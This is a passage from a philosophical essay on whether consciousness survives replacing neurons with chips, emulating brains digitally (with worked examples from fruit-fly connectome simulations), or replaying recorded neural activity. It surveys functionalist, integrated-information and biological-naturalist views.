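If someone built a chip that matched a neuron in every respect Cao mentions, including its gases, its learning and its sensitivity to caffeine, Cao would have no objection left, but Block still might. In a 2022 tweet that Pelczar quotes, Block says the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by converting electrical signals to chemical ones and back, and we would be foolish to think this unimportant. If he is right, Chalmers's fully silicon brain may lack something it needs for sentience, since digital links have replaced the chemical steps.

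Godfrey-Smith sees why brains would alternate between electrical and chemical signals. A brain that relied only on chemicals spreading through fluid would be slow, and one with only direct electrical connections would be fast but might not rewire itself easily through experience. Chemical synapses allow a nervous system to be both quick and adaptable. But he doesn't see how this alternation would help to explain why there is conscious experience. He thinks large-scale electrical rhythms explain more, though these too are a physical feature that a chip might lack.

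Block could reply that a property can be necessary for consciousness before anyone understands why. But then we need some other reason to think it is necessary. Its presence in every system we are sure is conscious is a weak reason, because all those systems also contain cholesterol, and we don't conclude from this that consciousness requires cholesterol.

Biologists could test Cao's claim about silicon by watching the living cells next to a chip. This test wouldn't work for Block's claim, because the missing ingredient he proposes need not affect what those cells do.

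### Choosing the grain

Cao's work leads to a view sometimes called fine-grained functionalism, which holds that minds depend on function, but on function described in so much detail that perhaps only living neurons could perform it. Cao quotes the philosopher William Lycan's remark that "neuron" can be as much a functional description as "pain". The more detail a functionalist includes in the description, the closer the view comes to requiring biology.

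It also comes closer to requiring an exact physical state, which no brain keeps for long. The table compares how a chip and an ordinary neuron would do at four grains.

| What the substitute must match | Would a chip pass? | Would the same neuron pass a day later? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average firing rate for a given input | Easily | Roughly |
| Spike times and learning, within the neuron's own noise | Perhaps | Usually |
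| Chemical signals and electric fields as well | Only with chemical outputs, or if its neighbours are chips too | Usually |
| The movement of every ion | No | No |

Consciousness can't require everything in the last row, because those details change within a day and people stay conscious. A defender of the third row must explain why a substitute has to copy chemical signals but not the details that change from day to day. One possible reason is that a neuron keeps doing the same kinds of thing even as the amounts change, but what counts as the same kind again depends on how finely we describe the neuron.

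Cao discusses William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale's objection to the common claim that humans and octopuses both feel pain although their brains are very different. They object that this relies on a coarse description of pain but a fine description of brains. The two brains have a lot in common when described as coarsely as the pain, and the two pains probably differ when described as finely as the brains. Similarly, a patient with a chip in place of a neuron might have a headache in the everyday sense, but not exactly the one they would have had with the neuron. Describing brains and experiences in equal detail helps us compare two experiences, but it doesn't tell us how coarse a match is enough for there to be any experience at all.

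Chalmers's rule was that a system's functional organisation must be specified in enough detail to determine what the system is disposed to do. If this means behaviour down to the last millisecond and millimetre, the rule requires copying almost every detail of the neuron, since almost any detail can make a difference that small. If it means behaviour in a looser sense, the rule needs a standard for which differences count. The rule identifies the organisation that matters to behaviour, and it is a further claim that the same organisation is what matters to experience.

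The functionalist therefore has the same problem of weights that arose earlier for physical identity. To say that a chip does nearly the same job as a neuron, we have to decide how much a late spike matters compared with a missing puff of nitric oxide. Experiments can set the weights for a stomach rhythm or a memory test, because we can see whether the rhythm continues or the patient picks the right picture. We can't set the weights for experience this way, because the chip was designed to leave the patient's answers the same.

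## Simulating a brain on a digital computer

A whole-brain emulation simulates an entire brain in enough detail to reproduce how it works. It can store each chemical's concentration as a number, whereas a chip placed among living neurons has to release real chemicals. The emulation keeps the mathematical pattern in which the brain's states follow one another, but loses the brain's physical layout, electric fields and metabolism, and the direct links through which one cell acts on another.

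### How a program updates a neuron

A model of the fruit fly's brain by Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, is simple enough to follow step by step. They started from a connectome, a map of every neuron and synapse that other researchers had made from electron-microscope images. Their program keeps two changing numbers for each of 127,400 neurons. One is the voltage v across the cell's membrane, and the other is the input g that the cell is currently receiving, both in millivolts. The numbers obey two equations:

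dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here V is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. In the first equation, the voltage moves towards its resting value plus the input, and in the second, the input decays.

A digital computer approximates this continuous change in small steps. Suppose that each step stands for 0.1 milliseconds, and that a neuron has a voltage of −50 and an input of 10. The processor then does the following:

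1. It reads both numbers from memory.
2. It calculates the change in voltage, 0.1 × (10 − 2) / 20 = 0.04, and writes −49.96 back into memory.
3. It calculates the loss of input, 0.1 × 10 / 5 = 0.2, and writes back 9.8.
4. It checks whether the voltage has passed the threshold of −45. If so, it records a spike, returns the voltage to −52 and keeps it there for 2.2 milliseconds of simulated time.
5. When a recorded spike is 1.8 milliseconds old, it looks up the cell's connections and changes the input of every cell on the list, adding 0.275 per synapse if the spiking cell excites others and subtracting 0.275 if it inhibits them.
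6. It goes on to the next neuron, and after the last one it begins the next step.

If a chip replaces a neuron in a living brain, the chip's output moves charge across the membrane of the next cell. In the simulation, two connected neurons are numbers stored as patterns of charge in memory cells, which may be far apart and don't act on each other directly. One neuron affects the other only when a processor reads the first number and rewrites the second, and the same processor may do this for thousands of other pairs. A number's location in memory is unrelated to the neuron's location in the fly's brain. The electric field around the computer comes from the computer's own circuits, and the computer draws power from the mains whatever program it is running.

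The timing is different too. Simulating one second of the fly's brain activity took about five minutes on one processor thread. The neuroscientist Anil Seth notes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2026) that only the order of steps matters in computation as Alan Turing defined it. A user could pause the simulation overnight and get the same sequence of states, whereas a chip among living neurons has to keep up with them.

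Some hardware falls between a conventional computer and a brain. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) concerns an Intel chip with many small cores. Each core stores the states of its own neurons and sends spikes to other cores as messages. This restores some of the physical links between parts, though each core still represents its neurons as numbers.

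### Eleven levels of detail

The fly program represents each neuron by two numbers and a list of connections, and leaves out everything else about it. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out eleven possible levels of detail for a simulation, and estimated how much computing power most of them would need to run a human brain at normal speed.

| Level | What the simulation tracks | Operations per second |
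| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Large functional modules, such as memory | No estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | No estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons and states of synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and metabolic products | 10²⁵ |
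| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Where the complexes are inside the cell | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Movements of single molecules | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | No estimate |

Each level simulates the brain at a different grain. A simulation at level 3 has no individual neurons, so it can't be a functional isomorph of a brain at the grain Chalmers had in mind. A simulation at level 4 has neurons but no ion channels, and it could include nitric oxide only as an extra rule. The largest supercomputers reached 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, so computing power is now a smaller obstacle at level 4 than the lack of a wiring map of a whole human brain.

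Sandberg and Bostrom thought that level 4, 5 or 6 would probably be enough. This assumes what they call scale separation: what happens at one level depends on the details below only through a few summary quantities. Computers have this property because engineers design them to. Seth notes that knowing the exact voltages in a working computer doesn't help to predict the next step of its program. He doubts that the same is true of brains, since evolution had no reason to keep the levels separate. Researchers may be able to test this with recently developed measures of how nearly self-contained a level of description is. But those measures concern how well a level predicts its own future, and the level that best predicts what a brain does isn't necessarily the one that matters to experience.

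### The simulated flies

Simulations of the fly brain show what level 4 can achieve in practice. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), two groups simulated about 15 per cent of the neurons before a full connectome existed, guessing many of the connections from the cells' shapes and positions. One group used simple spiking neurons and the other modelled ion channels in detail, but without the real wiring, neither could predict much about particular cells.

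Shiu and colleagues did much better with simple simulated neurons and a fly's real wiring, adjusting only one parameter, the strength of a synapse. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis fired in every run. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only 1 run out of 100. They compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on living flies, and 91 per cent were right. The figure falls to 84 per cent without one large set of tests in which most cells had no effect, which is an easy result to predict.

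The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, gap junctions, neurons that work without spiking, chemical signals that act at a distance, and internal states such as hunger. It also keeps every neuron silent until something stimulates it, so inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. This may be why the model failed to predict that a cell type called Phantom, which probably inhibits a cell that inhibits others, makes flies extend the proboscis. When Shiu and colleagues changed the model's assumption about glutamate, making it excite neurons instead of inhibiting them, the rate of false positives in their largest set of tests rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

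In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, cleaned itself and ate. According to the brain-emulation organisation Carboncopies, the company's chief executive then seemed to confirm that it had uploaded a fly, and the posts got millions of views. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes a smaller claim. The team had connected the model by Shiu and colleagues to a simulated body, and the two exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds. A handful of neurons set the fly's speed and direction, while separate programs trained to imitate walking flies moved its legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body. Visual neurons were active but barely influenced the fly's behaviour.

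*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. The researchers simulated 172,433 neurons from a fly's brain and nerve cord, kept the parameters of the earlier model, and put the network in a virtual body without training it. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the 32 odour sources in a series of arenas. When they rewired the network at random, keeping the number of connections each neuron had, it reached 18 per cent. When they replayed the original network's leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2 per cent. So the simulated fly needed both the real wiring and feedback from its surroundings to reach most of the sources.

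Of 15 pathways whose role in living flies is known, only 7 passed the tests the team had written in advance. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump couldn't drive the motor neuron for the jumping muscle until the team added an artificial link in place of a gap junction. In the simulation, a smell activated 68 per cent of the cells that store odour memories, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly, until the team reduced one group of synapses to 15 per cent of their strength. A steering neuron that turns a living fly towards the neuron's own side of the body turned the simulated fly the other way.

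Both models show that a wiring diagram determines a surprising amount of what a fly does, but neither is a functional isomorph of a fly, even at the level of individual neurons. If the simulated flies have no experience, a functionalist can attribute this to the lack of hunger and chemical signals, or to the silent neurons. The argument over whether simulation loses consciousness therefore concerns a much more faithful simulation than anyone has built.

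### Storms and sums

Searle often said that nobody gets wet from a simulated storm. Seth makes the same comparison, and adds that a simulation doesn't reproduce digestion either. Chalmers replied in *The Conscious Mind* that some properties depend only on a system's organisation, and that a good simulation does have those. A simulated calculator really adds, because adding needs only the right relation between inputs and outputs, whereas a storm also needs water. Neither example shows which sort of property consciousness is. Seth accepts that some mental abilities are like adding, since a program that simulates chess well enough does play chess. But he argues that we can be sure a simulated brain is conscious only if we already assume that computation is enough for consciousness.

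Chalmers's reply also requires the computer to have the brain's organisation. He thought it could, even though the simulated neurons don't act on one another directly. Each simulated neuron corresponds to voltages somewhere in the machine. If those voltages had been different, the voltages for its neighbours would later have been different too, in the same pattern as in the brain. This influence passes through a processor, but it is still real, just as the influence between neurons is real though it passes through a synapse.

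This seems right about whether there is causal influence, but it lets almost anything count as a part. Seth discusses Derek Shiller's worry that, if we may divide a system up however we like, even the water in a bucket might briefly match the organisation of a brain. Shiller proposes that parts must play their roles through their own causal powers. A neuron meets this requirement because it fires when enough current flows into it, whereas a memory cell just holds a charge until other circuits read it. A functionalist could count the memory cell and the circuits that update it as one part, but then all the simulated neurons would share most of their machinery.

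### Integrated information

Tononi's integrated information theory implies that this shared machinery determines whether the simulation is conscious. The theory starts from features that its supporters think every experience has: it exists for its own subject, is specific and unified, and has definite limits and structure. The theory then requires the physical system that supports the experience to have matching features. In particular, the system's parts must affect one another so thoroughly that cutting it in two anywhere would lose some of those effects.

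A quantity called φ measures this loss. Suppose that a system's present state leads to a certain next state with probability p. Now replace the influence of one part on the rest with random noise, and let q be the new probability of that same next state. Leaving out some refinements, including a matching calculation for causes, the loss is

p × log₂(p / q),

and φ is the loss from whichever cut does the least damage. Take two switches that copy each other at every step. Their next state is certain, so p is 1. Replacing either one's influence with noise turns the other into a coin toss, which makes q one half and φ equal to 1. If switch B copies A but A ignores B, cutting B's influence on A changes nothing, and φ is 0. A network in which signals travel only forwards therefore has a φ of 0, whatever its size. According to the theory, a system is conscious if its φ is greater than zero and greater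 than that of any system it overlaps with. The pattern of causes and effects among its parts determines what its experience is like.

Findlay and colleagues, including Tononi, applied integrated information theory to computers in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). They took four simple logical units that influence one another and designed a small computer, made of more than a hundred such units, to simulate them exactly. The four units form one integrated system, but the computer breaks up into many small systems with little integration. Running a different program doesn't change this, because a program changes the contents of the computer's memory but not how its circuits are connected. They conclude that a computer could simulate a human brain neuron by neuron without having that person's experience.

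The calculation shows what the theory implies, so it can persuade only people who have other reasons to accept it. Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing intelligent, would have a higher φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, which many readers took as a reason to reject the theory. Functionalists also object that φ can change while what a system does stays the same, as when a network with feedback is swapped for an equivalent one without it (the unfolding argument). They can grant that the computer's circuits are poorly integrated and still say that its simulated neurons depend on one another just as real neurons do.

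The theory gives biological naturalists little support either. Seth points out that it implies a machine with the right physical connections would be conscious whatever it was made of. Neuromorphic hardware might therefore be conscious, while an ordinary computer running the same model would not be.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is a mistake to treat computation as something that happens in nature. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) starts from the standard account, on which a machine carries out a computation only if there is a mapping f from the machine's physical states to the states of the computation, such that whenever the machine goes from p to p′, the computation goes from f(p) to f(p′). But voltages vary continuously, so someone, whom Lerchner calls a mapmaker, has to decide that 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts both count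 as a 1. A mapmaker needs concepts, and in Lerchner's view concepts come from experience. Lerchner concludes that experience must exist before there can be any computation, so computation can't produce it.

He illustrates this with a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. The series can be read as a melody or as a list of share prices, depending on the mapping, and nothing about the voltages makes either reading the correct one.

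A functionalist can accept this example. People decide whether a voltage stands for a note or a price, but functional organisation doesn't depend on what states stand for, so relabelling the notes as prices doesn't change it. Grouping the voltages differently can change the organisation, but this is the familiar problem of grain, and it affects brains too. A neuron's voltage also varies continuously, and physiologists group many slightly different events together as "spikes", though the neuron affects its neighbours whether or not anyone groups these events.

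Lerchner also argues that the meaning of a symbol has no physical effect, since a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because of pain. But pain doesn't make an individual ion channel open either. If pain nonetheless makes people cry out, it is presumably because a pain consists of many such events in a certain pattern, and a functionalist will say that a computer could contain the same pattern.

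Lerchner's argument doesn't depend on biology. He allows that an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution, not its program. But a running program is part of a computer's physical constitution. Loading it changes the charges in memory, which affect every later voltage. Lerchner gives good reasons to deny that a description of a brain could be conscious just by being a description, but his argument doesn't refute the functionalist's claim, which is about the physical process that the description fits.

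### Does life matter?

Biological naturalists usually think consciousness requires a particular ingredient. Schwitzgebel, in *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026), says that to rule out conscious computers they must show that nothing can be conscious without this ingredient and that ordinary computers can't have it.

Seth's main candidate is autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings, whereas a car factory does not make itself. Seth connects this with consciousness through predictive processing, a theory that what we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. The brain revises this guess to reduce the errors in its predictions. Some of these predictions are about the inside of the body, and they serve mainly to keep variables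 such as blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks they underlie emotions and moods, and that the whole system may have evolved to keep the body alive. Individual cells regulate themselves too, so he sees no level at which staying alive stops and mere computing begins.

A computer running a brain simulation doesn't rebuild its transistors, so for now it clearly lacks autopoiesis. Schwitzgebel answers with an imaginary solar-powered robot that checks itself for faults, orders snap-together parts and replaces broken ones. In *Stuff Matters* (2026), a reply to this and other commentaries, Seth objects that the robot depends on ready-made components, and says that a robot able to make its own from raw materials would be much closer to a living thing than any existing machine. Schwitzgebel thinks this is only a difference of degree, since people also must get some amino acids and vitamins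 ready-made from food. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, similarly doubts that most of the properties Seth discusses are unique to living systems.

Schwitzgebel's robot seems to fit the definition of autopoiesis to some extent, but it lacks the feature Seth cares about most, because it would run the same program whether or not it had just replaced a leg. Seth argues that in a brain, maintenance and signalling are the same activity. He cites a 2023 proposal by Chintaluri and Vogels that neurons sometimes spike to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. A simulation at level 6 could track those by-products and make the simulated neuron spike at the same moments, but the spikes would not protect anything, because nothing in the computer is at risk from the by-products.

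It is harder to show that consciousness needs autopoiesis. Seth relies on the free energy principle, which describes both perception and survival as ways of keeping a quantity called free energy low. He suggests that the free energy in metabolism and in perception may in some sense be physically the same thing, but acknowledges that this is much disputed. Two processes can follow the same equations without either needing the other, as a weight on a spring and an electrical circuit do. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes Seth's biological approach but says his reliance on predictive processing is probably a wrong turn. Every cell in an anaesthetised brain also keeps maintaining itself, so autopoiesis can't explain the difference between a conscious brain and an unconscious one. It could still be necessary, as oxygen is for a fire, but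 showing that would take other evidence.

Metabolism raises similar problems. In a 2016 paper, Godfrey-Smith emphasised the constant spontaneous motion of molecules inside cells, which a solar-powered computer lacks in the relevant form. Schwitzgebel found little argument in the paper that consciousness requires this motion. Godfrey-Smith replied that he had meant only to identify what might help us understand experience in animals like us.

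In a commentary on Seth, Cao, Gottlieb and Moore propose instead that a conscious being must have and integrate evaluative states of its own, so that things can go well or badly for it. A detailed brain simulation would copy whatever makes a person seek food and avoid injury. Whether it would thereby value anything depends on whether valuing is a matter of function. If it is, a computer could value things. Schwitzgebel adds that it isn't obvious why a conscious being must value things rather than simply register them.

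### Rhythms and chemistry

Godfrey-Smith's more specific candidate is the slow electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026), he distinguishes these from the faster spikes that neurons send to one another. The rhythms consist of ions moving back and forth across the membranes of very many cells, and they influence the spikes and respond to them. A program can calculate such a rhythm, but he denies that this is the same as the machine having one.

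Ordinary computers lack these rhythms. They have electrical rhythms, such as the pulse of the clock that times each operation, but those would be the same if the computer were running a payroll program instead of a brain simulation. Godfrey-Smith allows that future hardware might have the right kind of rhythms if its parts had something like cell membranes and its physical shape affected how the rhythms spread. Such a machine would not be fully alive, but it would resemble a brain more than present computers do.

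Some evidence suggests that consciousness needs the brain's rhythms. They change when people fall asleep, pay attention or go under anaesthetic, and similar changes occur in flies, bees and octopuses. In one experiment, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues could tell from a fly's brain rhythms which of two objects it was attending to. When they activated a reward circuit to make the less interesting object attractive, the rhythms shifted to match. Godfrey-Smith admits that this shows only an association, and that changing the rhythms directly would be more convincing. Researchers have done that in people, using an electrical device on the scalp to bring a slow rhythm into closer synchrony. The people did better at memory tasks, but that doesn't show that they experienced more. Rhythms also occur in jellyfish-like animals that probably feel nothing, and in some epileptic seizures the brain's activity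 becomes extremely rhythmic while the patient loses consciousness.

If the rhythms matter because they coordinate neurons, a simulation could include rhythms that coordinate its simulated neurons. Godfrey-Smith doesn't think two systems doing exactly the same things, inside and out, could differ in consciousness merely because of their materials. So he needs a reason to count physical oscillation as one of the things a system has to do, and not just as one way of getting neurons to fire together. His most speculative suggestion is that experience at any moment blends many things, such as a mood, a background noise and the feel of one's body, much as a large-scale rhythm combines many influences. The resemblance is appealing, but a simulated rhythm would combine the same influences.

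Block's candidate, the conversion of electrical signals to chemical ones and back, easily passes the first part of Schwitzgebel's test, because a simulation represents transmitters as numbers and no chemical crosses a gap. For the second part, Block relies on more than the fact that every creature we know to be conscious has this property. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), he argues that our evidence supports conflicting conclusions. Sophisticated computers look like better candidates for consciousness than insects if what matters is the role that states play in thought and behaviour, but insects look like better candidates if what matters is the biological mechanism that realizes those roles.

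The conflict is clear when we compare a living fly, which has the chemistry but few of the abilities, with a perfect simulation of a human brain, which has the abilities without the chemistry. Anyone who is sure that the fly feels something but is inclined to doubt that the simulation does is already giving weight to mechanism. A functionalist can answer that the fly's brain has enough organisation for simple experiences, and that the simulated human has more. Block's comparison shows that the biological view is a real alternative, but not that chemical signalling between neurons is the mechanism that matters. Gap junctions carry signals between neurons without any chemical transmitter, and it would be odd if those signals could contribute nothing to experience.

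### Aliens and frogs

Functionalists also have a reply that applies whichever ingredient a biological naturalist thinks consciousness requires. Schwitzgebel argues that intelligent aliens with very different chemistry have plausibly evolved elsewhere in the universe. It would be a strange coincidence if only creatures built like us were conscious, while others that behaved just as intelligently felt nothing. If several materials can support experience, anyone who excludes silicon chips has to explain which materials qualify and why.

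This argument works well against a requirement for carbon or for the particular transmitters our neurons use, but less well against Seth, who says explicitly that living things need not contain carbon. Aliens that evolved would presumably have metabolisms and maintain their own bodies, so even if they were all conscious, that would not make it any more likely that a simulation is conscious.

Schwitzgebel's other argument applies more directly to simulations. Suppose a computer matched a frog in everything a psychologist would normally study, including how it learns, what it notices and how it chooses between a meal and safety. Someone who says the frog is conscious and the computer isn't must hold that consciousness makes no difference to any of these. Schwitzgebel finds this possible but unnatural, and thinks anyone who asserts it should argue for it. A biological naturalist can reply that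 consciousness does make a difference in frogs, and that the computer gets the same results by other means, as an aeroplane flies without flapping. This reply is coherent, but it gives up one of the usual reasons for thinking frogs are conscious, namely that they do things that seem to require consciousness.

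## Replaying recorded activity and separating the neurons

A simulation keeps the pattern in which neurons influence one another but not the neurons themselves. The opposite change keeps the living neurons and uses a machine to make each one fire at exactly the times it did during an earlier experience. The neurons no longer cause one another to fire, and the brain loses most of its counterfactuals, since it would fire in the same way whatever was happening around it.

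### Zuboff's scattered brain

In *The Story of a Brain* (1981), Zuboff describes a rich young man whose body is rotting, except for his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath and use electrodes to produce the neural firing that a pleasant situation would have caused. They all accept what they call the neural theory of experience, which holds that the pattern of firing determines whether there is an experience and what it is like. The theory already lets them drop one condition of ordinary experience, since the young man can enjoy looking through a hole in a frozen pond without a pond or eyes.

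Then a drunken watchman falls into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The friends think of joining the cut neurons with wires, so that the halves can lie apart. One of them, Cassander, worries that closeness may be necessary for experience, and not just the usual way of carrying impulses between neurons. The others answer that the hemispheres couldn't know about the wires, and that if the brain had a mouth, it would report the same fun as before.

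Wires and radio signals both turn out to be too slow, so the friends fit each hemisphere with a cartridge that plays the impulses it would have received from the other. The timing is now perfect, but the halves no longer affect each other, so the friends have given up causal connection as well as physical closeness. They then realise that the halves needn't run at the same time, since each gets the right impulses anyway. Two laboratories can each run their half of the pattern on different days.

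Ten centuries later, billions of people want to take part, and each looks after a single neuron in its own bath. They have gone back to firing the neurons in the right order. Nobody explains why order should matter between neurons if it didn't between hemispheres. When a neighbour's bath breaks, a participant called Spoilar realises that his own neuron, which is of the same type, could do the work of both. One neuron of each type, firing repeatedly, could then serve for the whole brain, and if order didn't matter, each would only need to fire once. But neurons of every type are already firing in the heads of the people standing beside the baths. If a firing needn't belong to any particular brain, every possible experience is already occurring and the project is pointless.

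Zuboff also concludes that if so little physical activity provides every possible experience, nobody can treat their experiences as evidence about the physical world, including evidence that people have brains. The neural theory then undermines the evidence for it, unless its supporters keep some of Cassander's conditions.

Causal connection is the natural condition to keep. If wires join the hemispheres, each would still react if the other behaved differently, but if cartridges supply recorded signals, it would not. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, makes this reply on behalf of those who think that minds depend on computation. In the original brain, neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had not, whereas in the scattered brain B fires whatever A does. The scattered neurons therefore lack the brain's functional organisation, even though a list of their firings would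 be the same.

### Three steps and a green light

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, rebuilt Zuboff's story using techniques neuroscientists already apply to small numbers of cells. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every spike in her brain. They test the hypothesis that these spikes cause her experience by changing her brain in three steps and asking at each step whether she would still see green.

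In the first step, an electrode in every neuron plays the recording back using a voltage clamp, in which an amplifier injects whatever current will hold the cell's voltage at a chosen value. When experimenters used this method to replay a recorded spike on the sending side of a giant synapse in the squid, the receiving side responded almost as it had to the original. With every neuron clamped, the participant's finger presses the button again because the neurons that move it fire again.

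In the notation used earlier for functional organisation, the replay, as Gidon and colleagues describe it, replaces each neuron's rule f_i with

s_i(t+1) = r_i(t+1),

where r_i is the recording from that neuron. Both rules give the same values on this occasion, but the second makes no reference to any other neuron or to the light.

Anyone who thinks the participant no longer sees green has to reject the hypothesis, since the same spikes now occur without the experience. Anyone who thinks she still sees it has accepted that neurons needn't make one another fire, and goes on to the second step. Here the experimenters have replaced the receptors at her synapses with ones that light can block. When they shine the light, spikes still release transmitter, but the next cell can't respond to it. The spikes don't change, because the clamp was already controlling them all. Gidon and colleagues infer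 that someone who thinks she sees green in the first step but not the second must think that chemical events at the synapse matter in themselves. Someone who thinks she sees green in both steps must accept that cells with no working connections can support an experience.

In the third step, surgeons cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive and replay the recording into both it and the rest of the brain. If blocking the synapses made no difference, it is hard to see why cutting should. Someone might say that the participant still sees green after the cut but stops when the surgeons carry the tissue away. Distance would then affect experience, and we might wonder whether experience differs between large and small brains for the same reason. If she still sees green, the surgeons can continue cutting until her neurons are scattered like those of Zuboff's young man.

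One objection is that other events in the brain matter as well as spikes. For example, a clamp at the cell body has little control over the voltage in distant dendrites, so synaptic currents continue there in the first step and stop in the second. Gidon and colleagues reply that any such process can be added to the recording. If calcium, transmitter release or glial activity matters, the experimenters can hold that fixed too and ask the same questions again, at least in imagination.

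We can learn nothing from the participant's button press, because she would press it during the replay even if the light were red or the room were dark.

### What theories imply about the replay

According to Gidon and colleagues, many theories of consciousness give no reason to think that the participant ever loses her experience. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that experience comes from the firing of particular neurons, and those neurons fire at every step. Lamme's theory emphasises feedback between areas of the cortex, but if feedback matters only because it makes certain cells fire, a replay can have the same effect. Semir Zeki holds that separate parts of the brain have small experiences of their own, so the removed visual cortex might experience green by itself.

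Other theories do distinguish between the steps. If experience depends on the brain's electromagnetic field, the participant could lose experience in the third step, when moving the tissue changes the field. Integrated information theory implies that she loses it in the first, because the clamp overrides the neurons' power to affect one another. Searle's view is harder to apply, because he doesn't specify which of the brain's causal powers produce experience. Gidon and colleagues include a theory of their own among those that leave the question open. It requires certain large cortical cells to combine signals arriving at their two ends, and an electrode at the cell body bypasses that process.

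They are less convincing about global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. They say that a replay could reproduce the pattern of broadcasting, and they ask whether requiring real cause and effect would be an ad hoc way to avoid concluding that scattered brains are conscious. But broadcasting information means making it available to other systems, and during an overwriting replay no system uses anything that another sends. Functionalists have always included causal dependence in their definition. The experiment is a bigger problem for someone who identifies consciousness with a neural event, such as certain cells firing together, without saying whether it matters what makes them fire.

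Gidon and colleagues compare the brain to other organs. If a machine replayed the contractions of every muscle cell in a heart, the heart would pump blood, even though its cells no longer triggered one another. Replaying a stomach's activity would likewise digest food. They ask why a brain should be different. A functionalist can reply that pumping is an effect on blood, which contractions have however they start. Replaying a brain's activity, the functionalist would argue, is not enough for recognising a friend, because the activity would be the same whoever walked in. The two sides disagree about whether feeling something is more like pumping or recognising, as they did over storms and sums.

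If replay preserves experience, replaying the neural activity recorded while an animal was in pain would hurt it, and if not, replay would work like an anaesthetic that leaves the brain active. Gidon and colleagues hope that visual prostheses might provide some evidence. If neurons have to influence one another, stimulating a larger and larger area of cortex should eventually weaken the patient's visual experience. But this test has the same flaw as Schneider's chip test, because electrodes that imposed exactly the normal firing would leave the patient's reports unchanged even if their experience had weakened.

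### A device that does nothing

Gidon, Aru and Larkum later simulated a visual cortex of five neurons in *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025). It had two input nodes, and each neuron received signals from three of the others. Green light switched on both inputs and all five neurons fired, while red or blue light switched on one input and only one neuron fired. They recorded the voltages under green light and replayed them in two ways.

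A feedforward replay ignores what each neuron is doing and overwrites it. A feedback replay compares a neuron's voltage V with the recorded voltage V_rec and injects a current that depends on the difference, roughly

I(t) = k · (V_rec(t) − V(t)),

where k sets the strength of the correction. With no light, the device has to supply the input that is missing. With a red light, one of the two neurons that receive input from the eyes already has its usual signal and gets no current, while the device makes up the signal that the other lacks. With a green light, V equals V_rec in every neuron, so I is zero throughout. The device is switched on but does nothing, and the neurons drive one another as usual.

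Even so, the network could now respond to any light only as it does to green. Gidon and colleagues call the device a "counterfactual eraser", and they compare what happens when it is off with what happens when it is on but has nothing to correct. The neurons' activity and the causes and effects between them are the same in both cases. But if experience depends on computation, and computation depends on counterfactuals, the subject's experience of green may be changed or missing when the device is on. Switching on a device that does nothing to the brain would then alter the subject's experience, which they find paradoxical. They don't claim that five simulated neurons are conscious, and they invite readers to substitute any computation they consider sufficient for consciousness.

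The device does nothing only because the simulation contains no relevant noise. In living tissue, random molecular events would keep pushing the voltages away from the recording, and the device would have to cancel this noise and reproduce the noise in the recording. A case where the device does nothing is therefore unrealistic, but the corrections could be very small, and it would be strange if they resolved the puzzle.

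A functionalist could accept the result. Gidon and colleagues argue that the device counts as part of the system because it changes the rules by which the system moves from one state to the next, as anyone can confirm by changing the light. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the full set of rules should then expect the device to change the experience. Integrated information theory has the same implication, since φ depends on what a system's parts can do to one another. On that theory, even a brain whose neurons were all silent could be highly conscious, so its supporters already accept that experience depends on more than current activity.

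I think most functionalists would do better to deny that the device has changed anything that matters.

A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although the foam would stop it from breaking. Similarly, each neuron keeps its tendency to respond to its neighbours, although the device would stop that tendency from taking effect. On this answer, experience requires neurons that have the right tendencies and whose present states result from those tendencies. The subject then sees green whether the device is off or idle, and loses the experience only when the device, rather than the neurons' own tendencies, produces their states.

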